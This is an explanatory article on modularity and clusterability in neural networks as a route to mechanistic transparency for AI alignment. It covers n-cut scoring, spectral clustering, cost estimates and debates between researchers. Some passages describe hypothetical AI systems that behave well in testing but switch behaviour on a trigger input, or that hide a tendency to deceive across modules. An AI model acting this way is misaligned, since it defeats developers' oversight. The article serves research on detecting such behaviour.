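# Modularity and clusterability inside neural networks as a basis for AI alignment techniques

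## What counts as a module in a neural network

Modularity in a neural network is how far the network divides into parts that work largely independently. The word comes from engineering and biology. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, use it for any system that breaks down into relatively independent, replicable and composable subsystems. A computer program split into subroutines is one example, since a programmer can test, repair or replace one subroutine without rereading the rest. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, hope to treat trained neural networks in a similar way. But nobody writes the parts of a trained network by hand, so researchers first have to find out whether it has any. Clusterability is a narrower term that covers only the wiring, meaning how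 well a network's neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside and weak connections between them.

### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function (the activation function). The result, the neuron's activation, becomes an input to other neurons. A weight is thus the strength of one connection. A weight of zero means one neuron has no direct effect on the other, and the effect grows stronger as the weight moves away from zero in either direction.

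Most networks arrange their neurons in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for physicists, write the output of one layer as

σ(*Wu* + *b*)

where *u* is the list of activations from the layer before, *W* is the table of weights between the two layers, *b* holds the biases and σ is the activation function. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Researchers call such patterns features.

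Training sets the weights, which begin as small random numbers. A loss function scores how far the network's outputs fall from the right answers on a set of examples. An algorithm, gradient descent, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. If φ stands for all the weights and biases together, one step is

new φ = old φ − λ × (gradient of the loss)

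where λ, the learning rate, fixes the size of the step. Nothing in the formula refers to groups of neurons.

Two of the three architectures that appear in most experiments on modularity are the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and the convolutional network. In an MLP, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter applies the same weights at every position, and its output over the whole image is called a channel. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) counts each channel as one neuron.

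Most leading general-purpose AI models are transformers. A transformer that handles text reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention mechanism picks out the parts of the sequence that matter most for interpreting each token, and an MLP in each layer then processes the result. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) look for specialised neurons in these MLPs.

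Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, which discourages the network from depending on any one of them. A regulariser is a penalty added to the loss. Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, penalises the squares of the weights and so pulls them all towards zero, while L1 regularisation penalises their absolute values and tends to push many to exactly zero. Pruning deletes a network's smallest weights; Filan and colleagues pruned their MLPs until 90% of the weights were gone. In ablation, or lesioning, the experimenter switches off chosen neurons in a trained network, or overwrites their activations, and records what the network can no longer do.

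### Structural, functional and architectural modularity

Researchers use "modular" in three senses, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

A neural network is structurally modular when its neurons fall into groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Filan and colleagues treat the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and each connection is an edge, weighted by the absolute value of the connection's weight. They then search for a way to divide the neurons into groups with little weight between them, and score the division by its normalised cut. This calculation uses only the learned weights, so it doesn't require running the network on data.

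Functional modularity concerns what the parts of a network do. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) define a functional module as the subset of weights responsible for a target function, such as one subtask of the whole task. The experimenter chooses the target function, so one network can have large modules for broad functions and smaller ones for narrow functions. Csordás and colleagues check whether the network uses different weights for different functions and whether it reuses the same weights when a function recurs.

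Neuroscience offers a stricter test, the double dissociation, in which damage to one part must impair one function and spare another, and damage to a different part must do the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) apply this test to artificial networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. In practice the results are a matter of degree, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reserves the word "modular" for very pronounced functional specialisation. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) also require that a human can understand the sub-task, and they call the property local specialisation.

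A network has architectural modularity when its designer builds the modules in. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the usual form, in which a routing function chooses which modules to run on a given input and an aggregation function combines their outputs. In mixture-of-experts language models, for example, a layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Salatiello also counts ordinary layers as an implicit kind of modularity, but layers exist before training starts, so their presence is not evidence of what training produced.

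A network's structure may not match its function, as a small invented example shows. The network takes a photograph as input and classifies whether it shows a dog and whether it shows a night scene. It has two hidden layers of four neurons each. Group A has neurons A1 and A2 in the first hidden layer and A3 and A4 in the second. Group B has B1 and B2 in the first and B3 and B4 in the second.

Suppose a network computes a dog score and a night score using two groups of neurons, A and B. Strong weights connect the neurons within each group, and every weight between the groups is zero, so the wiring is as modular as it could be. Suppose also that B is an exact copy of A, so each group computes both scores, and the output neurons add the groups' results. Deleting A then halves both scores. The network has two structural modules, but they don't have distinct functions.

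For the reverse case, let A work out only the dog answer and B only the night answer, and let the weights between the two hidden layers be these:

| | to A3 | to A4 | to B3 | to B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| from A2 | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| from B1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| from B2 | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |

A1 and A2 are duplicates, with equal activations on every photograph, and so are B1 and B2. B3's input from group A, 5 × A1 − 5 × A2, is therefore always zero. The same holds for B4's input from group A, and for everything that A3 and A4 receive from group B. Deleting all of A leaves the night answer unchanged, and deleting all of B leaves the dog answer unchanged, so the network passes the double dissociation test. Yet all sixteen weights have the same size, so a method that compares the strength of these connections cannot find the boundary between the groups. Filan and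 colleagues and Hod and colleagues both use absolute values when they build graphs from weights, so their graphs would not show the cancellation.

The example is contrived, but structure without function also occurs in trained networks. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each, with dense connections inside each half. Each half received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. For this task, each half needs information from the other only about whether the other's digit is odd or even, so each could specialise in its own digit.

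Béna and Goodman varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that the network was allowed to have. They measured structural modularity with a standard quantity, *Q*, which compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. For this network

*Q* = ½ × (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*)

which runs from 0, when every connection is present, to ½, when there are none. They then measured specialisation in three ways. One was to attach a small readout to one half and see how well it could name each digit, since a fully specialised half should carry information about its own digit and little about the other. On two of the three measures, specialisation did not begin to rise until *Q* passed 0.49, which means fewer than about 1% of the possible connections. At *Q* = 0.35, already a high value, the halves could show little or no specialisation. In a later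 version of the work with halves of 25 neurons, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, again found only weak specialisation at values above 0.4. These are toy networks and the exact thresholds may well be peculiar to them. One counterexample is still enough to rule out reading a division of labour straight off the wiring.

The designer's boundaries are also an unreliable guide to function. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested Command A+, a language model whose router picks eight of 128 experts for each token. They recorded which experts handled which kinds of text and defined six families of sixteen experts: mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Then they switched off one family at a time. A family counted as a module if removing it damaged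 its own subject more than removing sixteen random experts did, and if the worst damage elsewhere was at most a third as large.

Only the Arabic family passed under Salomone and colleagues' conservative statistical rule. Without that family, the model's perplexity on Arabic text (roughly, the effective number of candidates for the next token) rose from 8.2 to 49, with much less damage to the other languages. Spanish and mathematics also passed under a looser rule, though Spanish did so by only 0.002. Salomone and colleagues draw no conclusion about mixture-of-experts models in general, which is reasonable because they did find distinct sets of experts for languages and for tasks when they analyzed routing in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

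These results may be mixed partly because an expert is too coarse a unit. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored individual neurons in six mixture-of-experts models by how much they contributed to the output on text from a given domain, such as medicine or code, and kept the top 6.25% for each domain. The sets of neurons selected using two samples of text from the same domain overlapped by 58–74%, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. These specialised neurons only partly followed the boundaries between experts. They were spread over experts that also served other domains, but the experts with a disproportionate share of a domain's neurons, which made up 13–23% of all experts, held 66–83% of the neurons that belonged to that domain alone.

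### Structure that nobody designed

*Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Huang and Fu, 2023) distinguishes explicit modularity, which a designer defines in advance, from emergent modularity, which appears during the training of a standard network. The alignment proposals depend mainly on the emergent kind. As Hod and colleagues point out, most networks people encounter have neither an architecture nor a training method meant to keep sub-tasks apart. Any modules in such networks would therefore have emerged during training.

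Whether it does so is hard to settle by argument, because the loss depends only on a network's outputs. In the dog-and-night network, replacing all eight weights between A and B with zeros would create two obvious clusters where none were visible, but it would not change the output on any photograph, so the loss would stay the same. Gradient descent on that loss alone would not favor either version. Weight decay would favor the one with zeros, because it penalizes fives and not zeros. So the answer can depend on details of training that have little to do with the task.

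A network trained on a task that divides neatly into parts does not necessarily become modular. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks trained on modular tasks reach non-modular solutions when their neurons have no noise. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks on five related arithmetic rules and found compact, specialised sets of weights when they used a penalty that drives weights to exactly zero. An L2 penalty, which mostly shrinks weights, gave larger and less specialised sets.

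Where a division of labour does appear, it may not be the one an engineer would choose. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to do the same addition on two separate pairs of numbers. A programmer would write one adder and call it twice, but the networks mostly learned two adders, specialised by where the numbers came in and went out, and hardly reused anything between them. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights needed for the first pair, a simple feedforward network still got 94% of the second pair's sums right.

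Even the choice of activation function can affect whether a network counts as modular. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step, on eleven cognitive tasks. They then compared two tasks that share no computation. With the softplus activation function, 74% of the neurons specialised in one task or the other, but with tanh only 30% did. Removing the most specialised neurons from the tanh network did not separate the two tasks at all, but removing particular combinations of activity across many neurons did. Whether that network counts as modular therefore depends on whether a module has to be a set of neurons.

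## How modules are supposed to make a network easier to oversee

The argument for modularity as an alignment tool depends on a broader argument for inspecting AI systems before anyone uses them. Daniel Filan, who led research on clusterability in neural networks, made the broader argument in 2020, as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He had no preferred design for a safe AI system, but wanted developers to be able to look inside whatever they had trained and tell whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He assumed that developers who could check this easily would do so, and would not release a system that failed.

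### From training to inspection

Filan expected developers to train powerful systems on simulated situations, and he doubted that any simulation could stand in for the real world. The world is too complex for anyone to simulate every situation that the chief executive of Amazon might face, for example. A released system also changes its surroundings, and people learn to exploit its habits. Some events cannot happen in training at all. Filan's example involved the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored as of 2020. A network could behave well on every test and then behave differently once it received the factors as input, and its developers could not test for this because they did not have the factors.

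A later experiment in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) shows a mild version of the problem. Networks were trained to predict the reward in CoinRun, a video game in which a character earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing before that. The networks had low error on test images from the game, but they made errors on edited images in which the character jumped up to the coin instead of coming down on it. In another test, 128 successive small adjustments to an ordinary image raised one predicted reward to 1,401. Standard interpretability tools exposed these errors but did not clearly show what the networks were computing.

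If tests can mislead, developers need some other way to judge a system before it acts. Filan rejected the alternative of starting with weak systems, scaling them up slowly and fixing problems as they appear, because someone always has to be the first to use a system of a given power, and problems might increase suddenly as power grows. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought training might provide enough assurance if a capable adversary searched for inputs on which the system fails. Filan replied that such an adversary would need to see inside the system to know where to look.

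Filan wanted mechanistic transparency, which means understanding a network well enough to say how its parts produce its behaviour on any input. Much interpretability work explains one output at a time. A commenter on Filan's argument illustrated the difference with chess. A human player might explain moving a queen into enemy territory by saying it seemed time to be more aggressive. For a program that searches through possible moves, the only explanation is that it analysed 918,912 moves and countermoves and this one had the smallest possible loss under its scoring rule. Filan thought the human's explanation was better at revealing chess mistakes, but the program's applies to every position and suggests a direct improvement, which is to search further ahead.

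*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) disputes this step, holding that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. Filan could accept that it isn't sufficient, since he pictured someone else devising a way to build aligned AI and developers then using transparency to check whether it had worked. But the claim that interpretability isn't necessary does conflict with his argument.

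Developers would also do without transparency if it made networks perform much worse. Filan hoped to train for it by adding a regulariser, and he cited results suggesting that this might not hurt performance much. Networks can still learn well when training confines their weights to a small random slice of the possible settings. Many different networks reach about the same accuracy on a task, so some of them might be easy to understand. Researchers had also trained networks that a small decision tree (a short chain of yes-or-no questions) could imitate.

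Shah objected that the slice has to be random and that simply using fewer neurons does not work, just as the existence of many professional basketball players does not imply that some are short. Filan agreed that this inference fails. Also, on the decision-tree task that most resembled ordinary uses of neural networks, recognising certain speech sounds, the tree scored about 0.75 and the neural network about 0.95, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Filan conceded that this method did not work very well and said it was a first attempt.

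Training networks to be modular is meant to make them easier to understand. Modern networks have up to trillions of parameters, and Filan notes that a single neuron can connect to more than 10,000 others, so nobody can read a network neuron by neuron. Filan and colleagues hope that an analyst could understand a modular network by inspecting each module and combining the results. Structural modularity also has a short mathematical definition in terms of the weights, so gradient descent can push a network towards it. Developers can measure it without running the network, which matters if running the network might be dangerous.

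Shah accepted that a mathematical definition makes a property easier to optimise, but he saw no reason why it should make the resulting network easier for people to understand. The duplicate-group network in the previous section supports his view. It scores perfectly on clusterability, but an analyst who finds its groups learns nothing from them about how either one computes the dog score.

### Five premises

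For modularity to do the work Filan wanted, five things have to be true of the network under inspection:

1. The network has modules, in the sense that groups of its neurons are both fairly separate and specialised in different jobs.
2. Researchers can find those modules with a method they have reason to trust.
3. People can understand what each module does.
4. The modules that people understand account for the dangerous behaviour.
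5. The modules combine predictably, so that understanding each of them and their connections is enough to foresee what the whole network will do.

Filan's first premise covers both structure and function. The network must divide into separate modules, and those modules must be specialised, or there would be nothing to learn from studying them one at a time. In 2020 the evidence was modest even for separation. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early version of the clusterability work, found that trained networks were usually more clusterable than random ones but still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". When its algorithm divided pruned networks trained on pictures of clothing into four groups, about 47% of the connection weight attached to an average group's neurons led outside the group.

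A network can satisfy the first premise and fail the second, like the dog-and-night network whose cancelling weights hid its two groups. Filan added the condition that developers should use a machine-learning system to find or interpret the modules only if they had already made that system transparent and verified it. Otherwise they would be relying on one opaque network to check another.

Some researchers have given up on the third premise. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* argues that neural networks in general will contain mathematical structures far too complex for people to understand fully. It proposes explaining a network in a formal language, with an explanation that is possibly as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would then use the explanation to estimate the average value of some quantity that depends on the network's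 outputs. This plan still needs the network to have structure, but not in pieces that a person can follow.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook because the first three could hold for most of a network but not for the part that matters. An analyst might understand the modules for grammar, arithmetic and geography while the system's tendency to deceive is spread thinly across all of them, or sits in structure that training has made hard to recognize. More hopefully, a system might keep its goals in a module separate from its knowledge and strategies, where developers could examine and change them, but nothing in the definition of modularity makes this likely.

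As for the fifth premise, harmless modules can make a harmful network. An assistant can benefit from one module that predicts what a person will believe and another that drafts messages, but together they provide the abilities needed to manipulate someone. The danger would lie in how one module uses the other's output.

### The cost of understanding

Shah doubted that developers would ever find mechanistic transparency affordable. Even if a network were made of neat modules, he expected the effort to grow at least in proportion to its size. He thought faster growth more likely, because he did not expect people to identify the modules easily even where they existed. Human oversight would then take up a growing share of the cost of each new system.

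He first guessed that understanding a system might cost 100 times as much as training it, a number he later said he had made up. He then made a rough estimate using image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Training one cost about $50. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training.

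Shah listed corrections that would lower the ratio. Counting researchers' time as part of the training cost would at most halve it, and so would counting the trial runs used to choose training settings. Counting data collection might cut it by a factor of ten. If all three apply in full, the ratio falls to 1,250. Filan agreed that even a ratio of 100 was probably too expensive. He expected later efforts to cost much less than the first, since Olah's group had presumably learned what to look for. He also thought a better theory of how networks organise their computation would help.

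Filan also pointed out that the cost of training grows faster than the size of the network, which leaves room for the cost of understanding to do the same. He used published formulas for language models, in which the loss falls in proportion to *C*^−0.05 when only the training budget *C* limits it, and to *N*^−0.08 when only the number of parameters *N* does. If one sets the two equal, a step he called "not at all obvious", the cost of training grows as

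*C* ∝ *N*^(0.08/0.05) = *N*^1.6

Shah thought this estimate was reasonable. So the effort needed to understand the network could grow somewhat faster than the network itself without becoming a larger share of the total. Whether it stays within that limit depends mostly on how many of the modules interact.

Suppose a network has *m* modules, that each takes *a* hours to understand, and that working out how two modules affect each other takes *b* hours. If each module interacts with *d* others, there are *dm*/2 interacting pairs, and the total effort is

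*am* + *bdm*/2

When *d* stays fixed as the network grows, doubling the number of modules doubles the effort. When every module interacts with every other, *d* is *m* − 1, and the total becomes

*am* + *bm*(*m* − 1)/2

which eventually grows as the square of *m*. With ten hours for each module and one hour for each interaction, the totals are:

| Modules | Hours if each interacts with four others | Hours if every pair interacts |
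|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 145 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 5,950 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 509,500 |
| 10,000 | 120,000 | 50,095,000 |

With ten modules, the wiring hardly affects the workload. With a thousand, the sparse network takes one person about six years of full-time work and the dense one about 255 years. Results from very small networks are therefore a poor guide to how much work large ones require.

To solve the problem, the number of others each module interacts with has to stay roughly fixed as networks grow. Cutting the interactions by a constant fraction is not enough. If each module interacts with a tenth of the others, going from 1,000 modules to 10,000 still multiplies the effort by about 85. Filan similarly describes non-modular systems as ones in which each component makes sense only in light of a large fraction of the rest. A good clusterability score does not ensure that the number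 stays fixed, because the score depends on the total weight between groups, and many weak connections can add up to the same total as a few strong ones. Analysts would have to be able to ignore the weak ones safely.

The calculation also assumes that modules interact only in pairs. If the fifth premise failed completely, any combination of modules could produce an effect that its smaller combinations do not, and there would be 2^*m* − *m* − 1 combinations to check, or more than a million for twenty modules.

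Comparing these growth rates with Filan's exponent for training quantifies the disagreement. Suppose the number of modules grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For a network 1,000 times larger, the effort of understanding it relative to training it falls by a factor of about 63 if interactions stay few, and rises by a factor of about 16 if every pair of modules interacts. The rise is sensitive to the exponent, and would disappear if training effort grew as *N*².

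Shah mentioned $100 million as the price of a training run for the kind of system that concerned him. If we extrapolate from his $50 classifier using Filan's exponent and assume few interactions, understanding such a system would cost about $22 billion, or 220 times as much as training it. With all of Shah's corrections to the original estimate, the figure is about $2.2 billion, or 22 times the training cost. If effort grew with the square of the network's size, the same two calculations would give about $190 trillion and $1.9 trillion. These figures apply a formula for language models to one pioneering study of an image classifier, so they are not forecasts. They do suggest that modularity with few interactions could make understanding such a system very expensive rather than unaffordable. Using AI systems as the analysts might lower the price of each hour, provided they are verified first,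 as Filan requires, but it would not change how the number of interactions grows.

The commenter who raised the chess example expected the dense case, and quoted Wei Dai's guess that a human-level AI trained only for capability would have too many interacting modules for any team of people to follow. The result would be "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", where the superintelligence is the training process. Filan answered that developers need not train only for capability. He thought it plausible that a regulariser could steer training towards simpler networks, partly because few people had tried. He also expected some intelligent systems to have a fairly simple mathematical core, like probability theory, though he admitted that his academic upbringing might have biased him.

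The commenter countered that the simple theories take far too much computation to use directly, so most of what an analyst must understand in a real system is its shortcuts. Filan replied that shortcuts often have a mathematical structure of their own, as they do in the study of algorithms. Neither had evidence from a system of the relevant kind. Filan also listed a related worry, that some of the information needed to analyse a network might be impossible to extract in any practical amount of time, even for a computer. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines limits of this sort.

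### Building a network up or taking one apart

Shah compared the difficulty of understanding a network to that of understanding a laptop. Despite a lot of training in computer science, he still did not understand how a laptop works at a mechanistic level, even though engineers design laptops to be understood and teachers have worked hard to explain them, advantages that a trained network lacks. Filan answered that only the developers need to understand a system, and that laptops are transparent enough to the companies that make them. No single engineer has to understand every logic gate, or even every subsystem, as long as somebody understands each subsystem and how it fits with the others.

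Shah dropped the example, but two plans emerged from the discussion. In the first, developers build a few small neural modules, understand them, use them to build larger ones, and repeat until they have an advanced system. This is close to how engineers came to understand laptops. In the second, developers train the whole network at once with a regulariser that encourages modularity, then try to understand the result. Shah compared this to studying a laptop that "fell out of the sky one day" before anyone had built one.

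His main criticisms concerned the second plan, the one that clusterability research serves. The first plan avoids much of the difficulty because developers know what each module is for before they add the next. But he thought developers who built modules one at a time would fall far behind competitors who trained whole networks at once. He suggested a compromise in which developers train a moderately capable network as a whole, work out what its modules do, and reuse those modules in training a more capable one. This requires modules that still work when moved to a new network, and a low normalised cut is not enough to show that they will.

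Either way, developers would rely on simplified descriptions of the modules, and Shah expected those descriptions to sometimes leave out details that matter. He observed that programmers presumably understand the code they write, yet it still has bugs. With several layers of description, an analyst could miss a dangerous behaviour altogether.

Filan proposed changing the module instead of the description. If the network would be safe as long as a module worked as described, developers could retrain the module until it did. He hoped that if they retrained each module separately, any remaining errors would be unrelated to one another and would make the system worse at its job but not catastrophic. Shah wondered why developers would not replace the module with the description, if the description ran fast enough. He guessed that this would work badly, because there may be no good descriptions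 that leave out nothing important. An experiment could test that guess by replacing one module at a time.

A more capable system may also use concepts that no person has. An analyst who finds edge detectors in an image classifier already knows what an edge is, and people are used to looking at images. Filan said he saw no way around the difficulty of unfamiliar concepts, although he thought people who learned a new concept could use it elsewhere. He was less worried about unfamiliar inputs, because specialists usually know what their data mean. They could work out the first modules from the inputs, then the next modules from the outputs of the first, and so on through the network. Shah replied that AI would surpass human understanding much sooner in subjects such as DNA and protein folding than in vision, so the specialists might run out of concepts after the first few modules.

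They also disagreed about which abilities would be hardest to understand. Shah expected image classifiers to be among the easier cases, and cited a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a harder one. Filan thought planning was more likely than vision to involve crisp algorithms that a person could write down. Most experiments at the time used image classifiers, so the results could not resolve the disagreement.

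Shah took this as a reason to look for an easier problem than deciding whether an arbitrary network is dangerous. He quoted the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argued that developers should design training so that deceptive systems do not arise, because anyone who has to detect deception in a finished network has already lost. Filan's plan partly did this, since it included a regulariser that encourages modularity during training. But a network that is easy to divide into modules can still be dangerous, so developers would still need to detect dangerous networks.

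Shah nevertheless wanted more people to work on transparency, because he saw uses for it that did not require a complete explanation of an advanced system. Researchers could train a small network in a test environment and check whether it had learned a forbidden kind of reasoning. They could show that a network was deliberately deceiving people when its behaviour alone might look like a strange bug. Understanding only the last layers might help an adversary find inputs on which the system fails. *Glass box learners want to be black box* describes a general trend towards this kind of pragmatism, which some might call pessimism about ever truly understanding networks mechanistically. Some interventions would also need only partial transparency. John Wentworth proposes redirecting a network's internal search process towards a different goal, which requires developers to find and understand only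 that process and how the network represents its goal.

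## Finding clusters in the weights

Anyone who wants to inspect or redirect a module has to find it first. In 2021, Filan and colleagues searched for modules in the weights using a scoring rule and search algorithm that Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik published in 2000 for dividing photographs into regions.

### Turning a network into a graph

In the graph of a multi-layer perceptron, the nodes are the neurons, including the input pixels and output neurons, and the edges are the absolute values of the weights. The graph is undirected and leaves out the biases. Filan and colleagues drop any neuron that loses all its connections in pruning, because it no longer does anything.

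For a convolutional network, the nodes are the channels of the hidden convolutional layers, and the graph omits the input and any fully connected layers at the end. A filter holds a small grid of weights for each input channel, and the edge between two channels is weighted by the sum of the absolute values in that grid. Filan and colleagues also tried the square root of the sum of squares and got essentially the same results.

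Three quantities then lead to the score. The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges. The volume of a group, vol(*X*), is the sum of its neurons' degrees. The cut, *W*(*X*, rest), is the total weight of the edges that join the group to the rest of the network. For a division into *k* groups, the normalised cut is

n-cut = *W*(*X*₁, rest)/vol(*X*₁) + … + *W*(*X*ₖ, rest)/vol(*X*ₖ)

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0 and *k*, and a lower total means a cleaner division. Without the volumes, the best division would often split off one weakly connected neuron. Dividing by volume prevents this because a neuron has no edge to itself, so if it forms its own group, all of its weight leaves the group and the group's term is 1, the maximum.

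### An example with four neurons

Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two hidden neurons, *c* and *d*. The table shows the weights of this network and of a copy with the same four weights rearranged.

| Connection | Original | Shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|
| *a* to *c* | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *a* to *d* | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| *b* to *c* | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| *b* to *d* | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the original, the degrees of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. The natural division is {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*}, with volumes of 2.1 and 1.9. The two edges that cross it have a total weight of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so

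n-cut = 0.3/2.1 + 0.3/1.9 ≈ 0.30

There are seven ways to split four neurons into two groups. For the shuffled copy, the best of the seven is again {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*}, but now the crossing edges weigh 0.9 and the volumes are 2.7 and 1.3:

n-cut = 0.9/2.7 + 0.9/1.3 ≈ 1.03

The n-cut can also be read as a probability. Suppose we pick one of the groups at random, then pick one of the connections attached to its neurons, with heavier connections proportionally more likely. Connections inside the group count twice because both ends are there. The probability that the chosen connection leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by *k*, which is 15% for the original network and 51% for the shuffled copy.

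This makes it easier to compare scores for different numbers of groups. If all weights were equal and each of *k* groups took an equal share of every layer, a connection would leave its group with probability 1 − 1/*k*. For two groups that is 50%, so the shuffled copy does no better than a network with no structure. For the 12 groups that Filan and colleagues normally use, it is 92%, which corresponds to an n-cut of 11. Their untrained perceptrons scored between 10.2 and 10.4, or about 85% to 87%. Some of the difference probably comes from chance patterns in the random starting weights, and some comes from the order of the layers, which gives certain divisions a lower n-cut in any network.

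### Searching for the best division

Nobody can try every division of a real network. The perceptrons in these experiments have up to 1,818 neurons, and finding the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem and converts the answer into groups:

1. Put the edge weights in a table *A* and the degrees on the diagonal of a table *D*, and compute the normalised Laplacian, *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*).
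2. Find the *k* eigenvectors of the Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives one number to every neuron.
3. Treat each neuron's *k* numbers as its coordinates in space.
4. Sort the neurons into *k* groups of nearby points with a standard algorithm, k-means.

Multiplying an eigenvector by the Laplacian only rescales it, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The multiplication takes each neuron's number and subtracts the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers, so a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. In a connected network, its eigenvector has the same number for every neuron, so it provides no information about groups.

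In the original four-neuron network, the second eigenvalue is about 0.296. Its eigenvector assigns 1 to *a*, 0.90 to *c*, −1 to *b* and −1.11 to *d*, so the signs alone recover the two groups. The sum of the *k* smallest eigenvalues is a lower limit on the n-cut of any division into *k* groups. No division of this network into two groups could therefore score below 0.296, and the one found scores 0.301. Because the eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, a developer can use them in a regulariser.

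The algorithm does not always find the best division. K-means starts from random positions and can settle on different groups each time. Filan and colleagues used ten random starts for most networks and 100 for the largest, where the results were less stable. A low n-cut shows that the algorithm found a good division, but a high n-cut is weaker evidence that none exists, because the algorithm may have missed one.

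### Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself

Uneven weights can produce a low n-cut by chance. If a layer has a few large weights and many near zero, some neurons will have most of their weight on one or two connections, wherever the large weights fall. Filan and colleagues therefore distinguish absolute clusterability, the n-cut of the network itself, from relative clusterability, which compares that n-cut with those of shuffled copies of the network.

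For each trained perceptron, they made 50 copies and randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. This preserves each layer's weights, and therefore its sparsity, but not their arrangement. For convolutional networks, they shuffled the edges between channels and left each small grid of weights intact. They ran spectral clustering on every copy and counted how many scored at least as low as the trained network. If none of the 50 copies does, the p-value is 1/51, or just under 0.02. With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101.

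The test needs a reasonably large network. Four different weights can be arranged in the four-neuron network in 24 ways. Eight of these score 0.30, eight score 1.03 and eight score 1.08. A third of all shuffles therefore tie with the original, so the test would not count the network as significantly clusterable even though it divides neatly.

Shuffling also evens out the neurons' degrees. In a network that reads handwritten digits, pixels near the centre may well have stronger connections than those near the edge, which are nearly always blank, and a full shuffle removes that difference. So a trained network could be more clusterable than its shuffled copies partly because some of its neurons are more strongly connected than others. Filan and colleagues partly addressed this with a second test on some of their pruned perceptrons, shuffling only the non-zero weights so that each neuron stayed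 connected to the same partners. The trained networks were still more clusterable than these copies, which were more clusterable than the fully shuffled ones. Both the choice of surviving connections and their strengths seem to contribute to clusterability.

### Results for perceptrons

The perceptrons had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Filan and colleagues trained them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. After 20 passes through the data they trained for 20 more while pruning 90% of the weights. They did this five times for each kind of regularisation and measured the n-cut before and after pruning. The averages for MNIST were:

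| Training | Unpruned n-cut | Shuffled copies | Runs below all copies | Pruned n-cut | Shuffled copies | Runs below all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

All of these networks classified about 98% of the test digits correctly, so accuracy explains almost none of the differences in n-cut. The pattern for Fashion-MNIST was much the same. Learning seems to be necessary for clusterability, since networks that failed to learn random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

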